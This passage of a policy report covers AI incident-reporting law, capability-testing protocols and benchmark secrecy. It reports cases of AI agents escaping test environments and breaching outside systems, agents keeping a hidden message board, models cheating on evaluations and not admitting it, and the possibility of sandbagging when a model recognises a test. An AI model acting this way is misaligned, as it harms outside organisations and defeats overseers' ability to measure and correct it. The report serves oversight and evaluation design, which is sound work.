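Both could be right, since a better sandbox might have contained these models, and a model that keeps trying to escape will find the faults in a weaker one. Congress can legislate without settling the question, but a report has to describe the test environment and the model's behaviour separately, because otherwise nobody will be able to settle it later.

### Reporting a capability before anyone is harmed

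The most direct federal proposal is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June 2026. PYMNTS reports that developers would have seven days from discovery to tell the Secretary of Commerce about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would decide which models are covered, and would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. The department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committees within 48 hours.

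Using one deadline for all three triggers is a weakness. Seven days is too long if the model is still inside somebody's server. Capabilities also often have no single day of discovery. Halden's model might write a working exploit on one attempt in 50 in March and on one in three by May. For capabilities, the seven days should run from the day a standard test places the model in a published tier, because a court can check that date.

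What the government does with the report also matters. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a process based on how people handle software flaws. Dual-use capabilities can do serious damage but may also help defenders. A finder, usually the developer but sometimes an outside researcher, would send its evidence to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to defenders, which are working groups that each cover one type of risk and have a lead agency. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public hears.

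For Halden, this might mean reporting in May that its model can reliably exploit phone software. The coordinator tells the agency in charge of cyber risks, which asks Halden to run the model on software that power companies use, so that the companies can patch it before Halden releases the model. O'Brien and colleagues give a similar example. Project Glasswing did much the same privately, but Anthropic chose who counted as a defender.

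O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator because they found that coordination problems had limited what the government could do with information reported under a 2023 executive order. That order, which President Trump has since revoked, required some developers to report on capabilities. Developers also have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the agreement covers sharing information on vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", but that the details of its use are unclear. A hospital or a water company would presumably receive no information directly through this agreement.

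### Making it cheaper to report than to hide

A good incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same document would be very useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Simple algebra shows how this affects a company's choice about reporting.

Suppose that an incident costs the company L in lawsuits and lost business once others know of it. If the company reports, it pays L. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability p, and then it pays L plus a fine F. Reporting is cheaper only if p(L + F) is greater than L, which means:

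F > L(1 − p)/p

With L at $5 million and p at 20%, the fine has to exceed $20 million. California's maximum is $1 million. If p rises to 50%, a fine above $5 million is enough. If legal protection also cuts L to $1 million, the threshold falls to $1 million, equal to California's maximum. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a legislature can greatly strengthen the incentive to report by improving detection and protecting reporters, even where it can't agree on large fines.

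A penalty for the incident itself adds to L and makes silence more attractive, while a penalty for a late, false or missing report adds to F and makes silence less attractive. Hochberg finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model of AI training, where penalising only the cheating that a monitor catches can favour concealed cheating.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from what they report, and GovAI would start with pilots. Full immunity would go too far, because Hugging Face shouldn't lose a claim for compensation when OpenAI reports an incident. A narrower protection would keep the report itself out of civil lawsuits but let the victim use logs, witnesses and any other evidence. A company that reported late or lied would lose this protection.

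For voluntary schemes, IAPS also suggests that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith. This might work on a small company, but a large one would hardly notice losing the money.

Outsiders offer the best chance of raising p. Hugging Face detected its own breach, and independent researchers found the wiki. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, which would give outsiders a way to report what they find. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was for another five days.

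Near misses need a gentler approach because a company can usually hide them permanently. In the United States, pilots report many of theirs to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes the names. This would work less well for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a report described a coding model getting loose in a developer's network in May, anyone in the industry could probably guess which company it was.

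### Too many reports

Suppose Halden's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one in 100,000 ends with an agent getting around some control. That makes ten events a day and 3,650 a year, most of them minor, such as an agent editing a file it was only supposed to read. If the law is vague about which events matter, a cautious legal department will report them all. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could overwhelm the people who receive the reports, as has happened at the CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material. They add that vagueness can also lead companies to report too little, if they fear that some reports fall outside the legal protection.

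The remedy is to require only a count of routine events, and a description of each serious one. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for much of this information, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. They also want the regulator to have a narrow power to revise the categories, because some kinds of event will stop being informative once everyone understands them. If the statute fixed today's list permanently, companies would have to file many reports about problems that developers had already solved.

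### The form

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, wants every mandatory report to include a standard set of details, partly because existing databases of AI incidents depend mainly on news coverage. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first public account left unanswered, including some from the researcher Stephen Casper. The form below draws on both sources. In the invented case, Halden's model escapes a hacking test through the Larder flaw and enters a photo-printing company's server.

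| Field | Halden's entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Control incident, with a victim outside the company |
| What the model did | Left its test environment and read files on another company's server; nobody had instructed it to |
| Start, detection, end | 4 May 2027; 6 May at 09:00; 6 May at 11:00 |
| How Halden found out | An alarm on network traffic; the system that monitors the model raised none |
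| Harm | No sign of altered files; Halden doesn't yet know whether the model read customers' photographs |
| Model and safeguards | An unreleased coding model with its hacking safeguards switched off for the test |
| Task and incentives | Find a hidden answer; a reward for the right one and none for giving up; the task may have been impossible |
| Weakness in the test environment | A flaw in Larder, which Halden has reported to the maintainers |
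| Earlier signs | Two blocked attempts to reach the internet in April |
| Who knows | The printing company, since 6 May at 15:00 |
| Evidence kept | Complete logs and a copy of the model as it was |
| Fix, and who checks it | A new test environment, which an outside firm will try to break before testing resumes |
| Still unknown | Whether other copies of the model did the same |

The "Earlier signs" field would have required OpenAI to mention its message board. The "Fix, and who checks it" field follows Hochberg's recommendation that developers report their incidents, their remedies and independent checks of the results to an independent body, because a fix may only have taught the model to hide the problem.

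The three times in the third row matter because a deadline that runs from discovery limits only the delay after discovery. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. Notice was fairly prompt once Anthropic knew, but the police still complained of a delay of about two months. Recording the dates of both the incident and its discovery lets a regulator see which companies are slow to detect incidents.

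### Deadlines and a draft

Existing AI laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but not for telling the owner of a computer when a model has entered it. This omission is strange because the owner, unlike the regulator, can change the passwords. When one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, the company took a month to tell the government, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. This suggests requiring a short first notice, which may be incomplete, and a full report later.

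| Trigger | Who must hear first | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to life or critical infrastructure | An authority that can act | As soon as possible, within 24 hours | 30 days after the danger ends |
| A model enters or damages someone else's system | The owner, then the regulator | Owner within 24 hours, regulator within 72 | 30 days after containment |
| Other serious harm | The regulator | 72 hours | 30 days |
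| A control incident inside the company, or a serious near miss | The regulator | 15 days | If the regulator asks |
| Minor near misses | The regulator | Every three months, as counts by type | None |
| A model reaches a published capability tier | The coordinator | 7 days after the test, and before any outside access | 30 days |

Halden's alarm went off on Thursday 6 May at 09:00, so the printing company must hear by 09:00 on Friday and the regulator by 09:00 on Sunday. The clauses behind the table might read:

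1. The duty applies from the start of training, whether or not the model is on the market.
2. It falls on the developer, and on any evaluator that runs the model.
3. Each deadline starts when the organisation reasonably suspects that the event has happened. Nobody has to prove deception or intent first.
4. The organisation must keep the logs and a copy of the model until the regulator releases them.
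5. A report made on time and in good faith is not evidence against the sender in a civil case. The facts in it remain open to proof by other means.
6. The regulator may add, merge or drop categories after public consultation.

The second clause addresses a case in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked. Under the draft, the laboratory and Google would each have had a deadline to report the incident, and neither could have left the reporting to the other.

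The next table runs real events through the rules.

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in the states? | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the message board | Probably not | Probably not | Regulator within 15 days |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Disputed | Probably not | Hugging Face within 24 hours, regulator within 72 |
| The German wiki | Doubtful | Probably not | Owner within 24 hours, regulator within 72 |
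| The visa applications | Doubtful | Probably not | State Department within 24 hours, regulator within 72 |
| A model reaches a hacking tier in a test | No | No | Coordinator within 7 days |

The draft might have done the most good in the first row's case, but its deadline may have been too long. The agents rebuilt their board within two days, so a report on day 15 could have arrived after the break-in. To prevent another break-in, a drafter could require the developer to stop every copy of the model involved until the developer has explained the near miss. This would be much more burdensome than filing a form, and it would halt some tests unnecessarily.

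The wiki is a harder case because OpenAI's monitoring never caught it, so no deadline would have started during the two months when the agents were posting. Hennis notes that the Code already lists monitoring of public forums as one way a developer may watch its models after release. The draft could make that monitoring compulsory and extend it to models still in testing.

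## What a testing protocol must specify

The seven-day deadline for reporting a dangerous capability starts only when a standard test puts a model in a published tier. If Halden could design the test itself, it could make that very unlikely. A testing protocol therefore has to settle every choice that could change the result.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

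### The harm scenario and the tasks

A protocol should first specify who might do what harm and how the model would help them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In its sample scenario, a small group with at most undergraduate science degrees and about $15,000 tries to make a highly dangerous pathogen or toxin. Given that scenario, a reader can judge whether questions about laboratory troubleshooting measure a relevant capability.

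In AISI's scenario, an attacker already has access to a company's network and tells the model to take it over. Each expert-level exercise tests only one of the skills this requires, by having the model exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. In the simulated attack, "The Last Ones", the model must use many skills in sequence, from exploring the network to controlling all of it.

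The protocol must also list how the test differs from real life. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article, says more generally that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

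Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Mythos did not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that centres on the systems that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems.

The tasks must also be new to the model and hard enough to test it. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos was solving all six of AISI's longest exercises on every attempt, so those exercises could no longer measure its limits. Changing a test's format can make it harder. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned a published set of multiple-choice biology questions into open-ended ones for its o3 model. The new test was harder and more realistic, but its scores could not be compared directly with other models' results on the original.

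### The version and its safeguards

A protocol should record the exact version of the model tested, who ran it and with what settings. The name "Claude Mythos Preview" is not precise enough, because AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of that model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer one finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The operator and settings matter because some cheaper ways of running a model weaken it.

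The protocol should also record which safeguards were on. If Halden's model scores badly at hacking, it may lack the skill, or it may have refused to try. To learn what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards, Halden should test the version with the fewest safeguards. It should test the version customers get if it wants to measure how well the safeguards work. AISI did not state which safeguards were active in the April test.

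Testing a model with few safeguards can harm outsiders. On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test, and found that some of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations. This happened in a single exercise, which AISI had run 122 times across several models with access to the open internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no real-world harm and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests. A protocol should require both from the start, even though tighter controls may prevent testers from seeing some of what a model can do.

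### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and it can determine a test's result by itself. When AISI limited GPT-5.5 to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, the model solved five of the six longest exercises every time. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. AISI reasonably uses the low limit to compare models over the years, but someone who saw only those scores would underestimate the model. For The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit.

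McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found the same effect more widely. They gave up to 12 models between 10 and 1,000 times the usual token budgets on seven sets of tasks. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets. A test with a small, fixed budget may therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation of models by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets. Results at the top of the range help show what well-funded attackers could do, while those at the bottom help show what almost anyone could do.

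A protocol must also specify whether the model gets feedback. In some of the tests, the model learned after each answer whether it was right and could try again. This is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. It would be less realistic for a biological recipe, because finding out whether it worked might take weeks in a laboratory.

Testers can also go wrong by adjusting their prompts until the model does well on the same tasks they will report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, calls this one of the "most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets. With 50 exercises, Halden might use 3 to explore, 36 to tune its prompts and tools, and 11 for the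 final result. Eleven is not many, so Halden would do better to start with more exercises.

### What three successes in ten can support

Ten attempts are few enough that luck has a large effect on the score. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

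For p = 0.3 and n = 10, this gives about 11% to 60%. AISI's result could plausibly have come from a model that succeeds one time in nine or from one that succeeds more than half the time.

The newer version's score of 6 out of 10 has an interval of about 31% to 83%, which overlaps with the first. If both versions had the same true rate of 45%, their scores would differ by three or more about one time in four. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better, but the case is stronger because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower.

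Uncertainty about the rate doesn't make the result reassuring. If the true rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

Even at the bottom of the interval, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about two times in three. This assumes the attacker can keep trying, which is plausible on an unmonitored network. A defender who noticed the second attempt and changed the passwords would lower the odds considerably.

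Now suppose the model had failed all ten times. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a developer couldn't conclude from this result that the model can't carry out the attack. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

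All of these figures concern one simulated network, The Last Ones. More attempts would show how reliably Mythos can take over that network, but finding out how many others it could take over requires testing it on more networks. In work on this kind of problem, NIST, the US standards agency, applied more elaborate statistical models to test results from 22 language models. In many cases, these statistical models measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

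The 73% figure is ambiguous in a different way, because it is an average over exercises that Mythos attempted five times each. At one extreme, the model might solve 73% of the exercises every time and the rest never; at the other, it might have a 73% chance on every attempt at every exercise. An attacker with five attempts per exercise would solve 73% of them in the first case and 99.9% in the second. A protocol should therefore require results for each task as well as the average.

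### Best performance for misuse, worst for safeguards

Someone using a model to break into a network needs only one attempt to work, so a misuse test should measure the model's best performance, with good tools and repeated attempts. A safeguard test should measure the safeguard's worst performance, because a safeguard has to work every time.

A model can score very differently on these two measures. A model with a 30% success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but its chance of succeeding all ten times is about 1 in 170,000.

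*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this gap with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

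Consistency has to be measured directly because it can't be calculated from the single-try score. If every try were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 tries in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions.

When one of the 12 best models made a mistake within a family of four variants, it usually got only one variant wrong. If safeguards fail in a similar way, a model that refuses a harmful request in three wordings may still answer the fourth. Kelly and colleagues did not test safeguards, and they kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, which probably makes the differences between wordings look larger. Their figures therefore shouldn't be applied directly to refusals. But even a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests will let at least one through in 100 attempts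 about 63% of the time, if each attempt is independent.

### The baseline

A score needs something to compare it with. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. In its tests, Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mosk cites a second comparison, from ExploitBench, a US government test of how many attack goals a model achieves when it writes exploits. Mythos scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1.

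Human baselines depend heavily on who takes part and how. For its separate hacking exercises, AISI timed experts on just over a third and estimated the rest, with few timings for the longest exercises. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, a person working alone got about 91% of the sampled questions right, below the best models' single-try scores.

Comparing models is cheaper, but a regulator who knows that a model is better than last year's still doesn't know whether either one is dangerous. For misuse, the best baseline is probably the most capable model that anyone can download, because attackers already have access to it.

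### The scoring

Checking whether the model produced the flag is not enough to score AISI's exercises, because the model can get the flag by cheating, for example by searching the web for the answer. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 7.8% for Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In a test with ten attempts, one success obtained by cheating would raise a score of 2 out of 10 to 3 out of 10.

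A test run should count as a success only after somebody has checked its log. A program can do this if people have compared its decisions with their own on a sample of runs. The protocol should keep a separate record of runs in which the model cheated instead of discarding them, because a model that attacks the wrong computer to win a test may have caused an incident that its developer must report.

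Testers should also record partial progress separately. Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but three of those attempts reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Partial progress like that should not trigger a tier for complete attacks, but it would be a warning to a regulator that a model was getting close.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or take more care to refuse harmful requests than it would with a customer. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign of recognition in what the model writes, but warns that the absence of such signs doesn't prove the model was unaware of the test. Measuring recognition that a model doesn't express is an open research problem.

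A protocol can remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, such as a server named "test-target". The EU's Code also mentions fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that a model isn't using. Neither method is certain to work. In misuse tests, evaluators can trust a checked success more than a failure, because a model can fail on purpose but can't take over a network unless it has the skill. In safeguard tests, the good result is the less reliable one, because the model might produce it only when somebody is watching.

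### The result that triggers a tier

The protocol must set the threshold for a dangerous result before the first attempt. AISI set no threshold for its test, so 3 successes in 10 attempts had no automatic consequence. If Halden got the same result and only then chose a threshold, it could define a dangerous model as one that succeeds at least half the time, and the model would fall below that.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, and whether they set those ranges in advance. In their example, an evaluator records beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score of 60% or more would be some evidence that it has them, and would require further testing.

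For Halden, suppose the tier covers any model that can take over a small, undefended company network without human help. A simple rule would allow 60 attempts and put the model in the tier if one checked attempt succeeds. If all 60 fail, the model stays out, because a success rate above about 5% is then unlikely.

One success should be enough evidence, because a model is very unlikely to get through some 30 steps by luck, and checking the log should catch most cheating. If the rule required three successes, a model with a true success rate of 5% would be left out of the tier about 42% of the time. Under the one-success rule, however, a model with a true success rate of only 1% would have a 45% chance of being placed in the tier.

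Halden must also label each run as debugging or testing before it starts. Otherwise it could get an unwelcome success on attempt 40, decide that the first 40 attempts were debugging, and start again.

### How the existing standards compare

Appendix 3 of the EU's Code (Samwald et al.) is the closest thing to a legal standard for these tests, although it binds only companies that have signed the Code. It requires accurate results, relevance to conditions outside the test, and enough documentation for others to reproduce the work. Testers must put in at least as much effort as the attackers in the harm scenario would. If those attackers are ten professionals working for several months, an afternoon of trying prompts isn't enough. Developers must also test whether their safeguards withstand deliberate attacks.

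Under the appendix, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The voluntary American review lasts up to 30 calendar days, which leaves little time for a second round of tests. But the appendix applies only to full risk assessments, so the lighter tests that the Code requires between them need not meet its standard.

STREAM's 28 criteria cover only reporting, so a developer could run a very poor test, describe it honestly and satisfy all of them. The two documents therefore complement each other. STREAM's first version is for chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expect extending it to cybersecurity to be fairly straightforward.

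| | EU Code | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Develop scenarios for each risk | Describe the attacker, the route to harm and the capability | Define the purpose and what the test measures |
| Version and safeguards | Give testers the version with the fewest safeguards | State the exact version and active safeguards | Record both, and any attempts to get around safeguards |
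| Effort | Match the relevant attackers and the expected use | Describe the methods | Tune and report on separate tasks |
| Attempts | No set number | State the number of runs and the uncertainty | Run several per task |
| Baseline | Compare with people where applicable | Describe the people and their scores, or explain why there are none | Use a statistically sound one where it helps |
| Scoring | Describe it | Describe it, including quality checks | Check automated graders against human judgement |
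| Result that triggers a tier | Tiers must be measurable, but the developer sets them | State the score ranges and whether they were fixed beforehand | Does not cover interpretation |

American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on choosing, running and reporting tests, and the International Network built on it. The Network's guidance leaves out safeguard tests and most of the problems specific to testing agents, so it only partly covers a test like The Last Ones.

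In August NIST (2026) opened another draft for comment. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This would suit a hospital choosing a chatbot, but a regulator comparing Halden with its competitors needs to give them all the same test.

### A model protocol

The regulator would set the entries below, which would be the same for every developer except for the details of the model. Who runs the test and how much of the protocol the public sees are separate decisions.

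| Part | Entry for Halden's coding model |
|---|---|
| Harm scenario | A small criminal group has one employee's password and wants to control the company's network |
| Tasks | Three simulated company networks that the model has not seen, each needing about 30 steps; a fourth, with active defenders, for information only |
| Differences from real life | On the first three networks, nobody is watching and alarms have no consequences |
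| Version | The exact identifier, the date, and the servers and settings used |
| Safeguards | Off for the misuse test; on, as customers get them, for the safeguard test |
| Containment | No open internet; live monitoring; a named person who can stop every run |
| Effort | Professional hacking tools; tuning on other networks only; up to 100 million tokens per attempt, with progress also recorded at 2.5 million and 10 million |
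| Attempts | 20 on each of the first three networks, all labelled in advance and all counted |
| Baseline | The times of three professional testers, and the score of the best downloadable model |
| Scoring | The model controls the main server, and a reviewer finds no cheating in the log; steps completed and cheating go in separate entries |
| Recognition | Reviewers record every sign that the model noticed the test |
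| Result that triggers the tier | One checked success in 60: in the tier. None in 60: not in the tier. Fewer than 60 attempts and no success: treated as in the tier until Halden finishes |
| Safeguard test | 50 harmful requests in ten wordings each, ten times per wording, followed by specialists trying to get around the safeguards; the main result is the request that gets through most often, not the average |
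| Time | At least 20 business days |

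## Deciding which parts of a test are published

The regulator that sets Halden's protocol also has to decide who may read it. It can publish the number of attempts without harm, but publishing the layout of the simulated networks could ruin the test, because the next model might learn the layout in training.

### What publication makes possible

Other people can repeat a published test, use it to compare models, and find its mistakes. ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, is a good example. Lee and Brumley (2026) built it at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model gets a flaw and its patch, and earns credit for up to 16 steps towards a working exploit. Lee and Brumley released the code and the test environments, and locked every component to one version so that later reruns will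 use the same software.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for testing AI models, runs its own version of ExploitBench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) publishes scores for Mythos, its American rivals and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 21.4. Because these scores are public, Mosk, an economist in London, could use them to show how large a lead the Glasswing firms had.

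Publication also exposes discrepancies. Later in July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same test and did not explain the change. The cause might be a different setting or a mistake. Outsiders can investigate because the test and the model are both free to download. Lee and Brumley tried each flaw three times, and the 123 attempts cost about $800 for an earlier GLM model and about $25,000 for Mythos Preview. Most outsiders couldn't have bought access to Mythos Preview.

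Some mistakes are in a test's design. Anthropic describes ExploitGym, a similar test with 898 patched flaws. Its makers published enough detail for Lee and Brumley to point out that some models got about eight times as many turns as others within the two hours allowed. A model on a slow server could therefore look less skilled than it was.

### Three reasons to hold something back

Published questions leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. A model that has seen the answers can then score well without having the skill. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on a public set of software problems and 19 points behind on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private. The larger gap on the private test is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because the two tests measure different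 kinds of work. NIST also found that agents had obtained solutions in some of its own tests, so a published answer can spoil a test even if no model has trained on it.

Publishing some parts of a test would help attackers. ExploitBench is fairly safe to publish because every flaw in it already has a public patch, but publishing the logs is riskier. Lee and Brumley released the logs of the publicly available models, only one of which ever completed an attack, and it did so on only one flaw. Mythos Preview's logs would contain working exploits for 18 flaws, which attackers could use against anyone who hasn't updated. But without those logs, outsiders can't check the most striking result for cheating.

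Protecting trade secrets is also a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a test, though it is easy to overuse. Halden may have spent months developing the tools and prompts that get the best performance from its model, and a competitor could copy them if they were published. But if the regulator writes the test, very little of it belongs to Halden. Wanting to hide a bad result from customers doesn't make it a trade secret.

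### Who should see what

Three levels of access are probably enough. Anyone can read public material. Restricted material goes to the regulator and to testers it has vetted. Secret material stays with the people who run the test and a few reviewers who check its quality, so the developer doesn't see it.

| Part of the test | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Public, in general terms | Readers need it to judge whether the tasks are relevant |
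| Kinds of task, and how they differ from real life | Public | They show the test's limits without giving away answers |
| Model version, safeguards, effort and number of attempts | Public | Nobody can compare two scores without them |
| Scoring rule, and the result that triggers a tier | Public | Developers should know the rule they have to meet |
| Baseline, and results for each numbered task | Public | An average can hide a model that always succeeds at a few tasks |
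| The developer's own tools and prompts | Restricted | They may be trade secrets, but testers need them to repeat the result |
| Full logs | Restricted | They may contain exploits, but testers need them to look for cheating |
| Questions in use, and their answers | Secret | Models could train on them |
| Retired questions | Public, unless dangerous | Outsiders can then check old results |
| Unpatched flaws | Secret, except from the maintainer | Attackers could use them |
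| Dangerous biological detail | Secret | No patch will ever make it safe |

Someone with only the public entries couldn't rerun the test exactly, because the questions are missing, but could build a similar test and see whether it gave similar results. A vetted tester could repeat the original test.

Publishing the scoring rule is safe only if knowing it doesn't help a model cheat. ExploitBench chooses new random values for every run, so a model can't pass by printing a memorised answer.

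### The classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409 keeps almost everything about its tests secret. It classifies the process for measuring AI models' hacking skills and lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can decline the 30-day review but can't opt out of the assessment, and may never learn the result.

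The order did not classify the voluntary framework for the review, but the administration kept it private as well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies at an August briefing could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory. Industry sources told Semafor that firms that missed the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

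There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Classified questions are unlikely to end up in training data. The National Security Agency (NSA) probably knows attack techniques that it can't reveal, and a test based on them could be better than any public one. A developer that doesn't know the threshold also can't train its model to stop just short of it, but this argument is weaker because knowing the threshold is little help to a developer that hasn't seen the questions.

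Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for funding. This would take more time and money, but it would allow an independent check without publishing anything. It would do less to address the concern, raised in Tech Policy Press, that an opaque system undermines trust abroad, because foreign governments would still have to trust the US government's account of the results.

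| | Classified benchmark | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Classified | 41 known flaws in one browser engine |
| Result that counts as dangerous | Classified | None set |
| Scores | Shared "as appropriate" | Published by model |
| Who can find a mistake | Officials with access | Anyone |
| Consequence of a high score | The model becomes a "covered frontier model" | None |

Neither would work alone as a legal test, because nobody outside the government can challenge the first, and the second covers too little and has no threshold. A regulator could run a public test and a secret one on the same model. If the model did much better on the public test than similar models with the same score on the secret test, the regulator would have reason to suspect contamination.

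A government can also stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for publication to resume. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits CAISI with showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. CAISI did publish the two July assessments, but both assess Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison. If the public is meant to learn how dangerous domestic models are, the statute has to require publication.

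### Partial solutions

The most common compromise is to **publish the methods but keep the questions private**. PortBench does this, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST programme that will grade models on exclusive data. But outsiders can't tell whether the questions are good.

Private test questions may not stay private. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it had to send its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. A contract can forbid a developer from keeping or reading them, but a tester would struggle to prove a breach.

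Publishing a sample of questions lets outsiders inspect part of a test, though those questions can't be used again. If 20 of a test's 200 questions are faulty and the regulator publishes ten at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is faulty is about two in three. If it publishes 20, the chance is nearly nine in ten. The selection has to be random because an evaluator who chooses the questions will choose good ones.

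**Retiring and releasing old question sets** has little downside once models score close to the maximum on them. Epoch AI explains that early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 hid much of the gap between them because both models were near the maximum score on the tests used. Newer tests such as ExploitBench revealed the gap.

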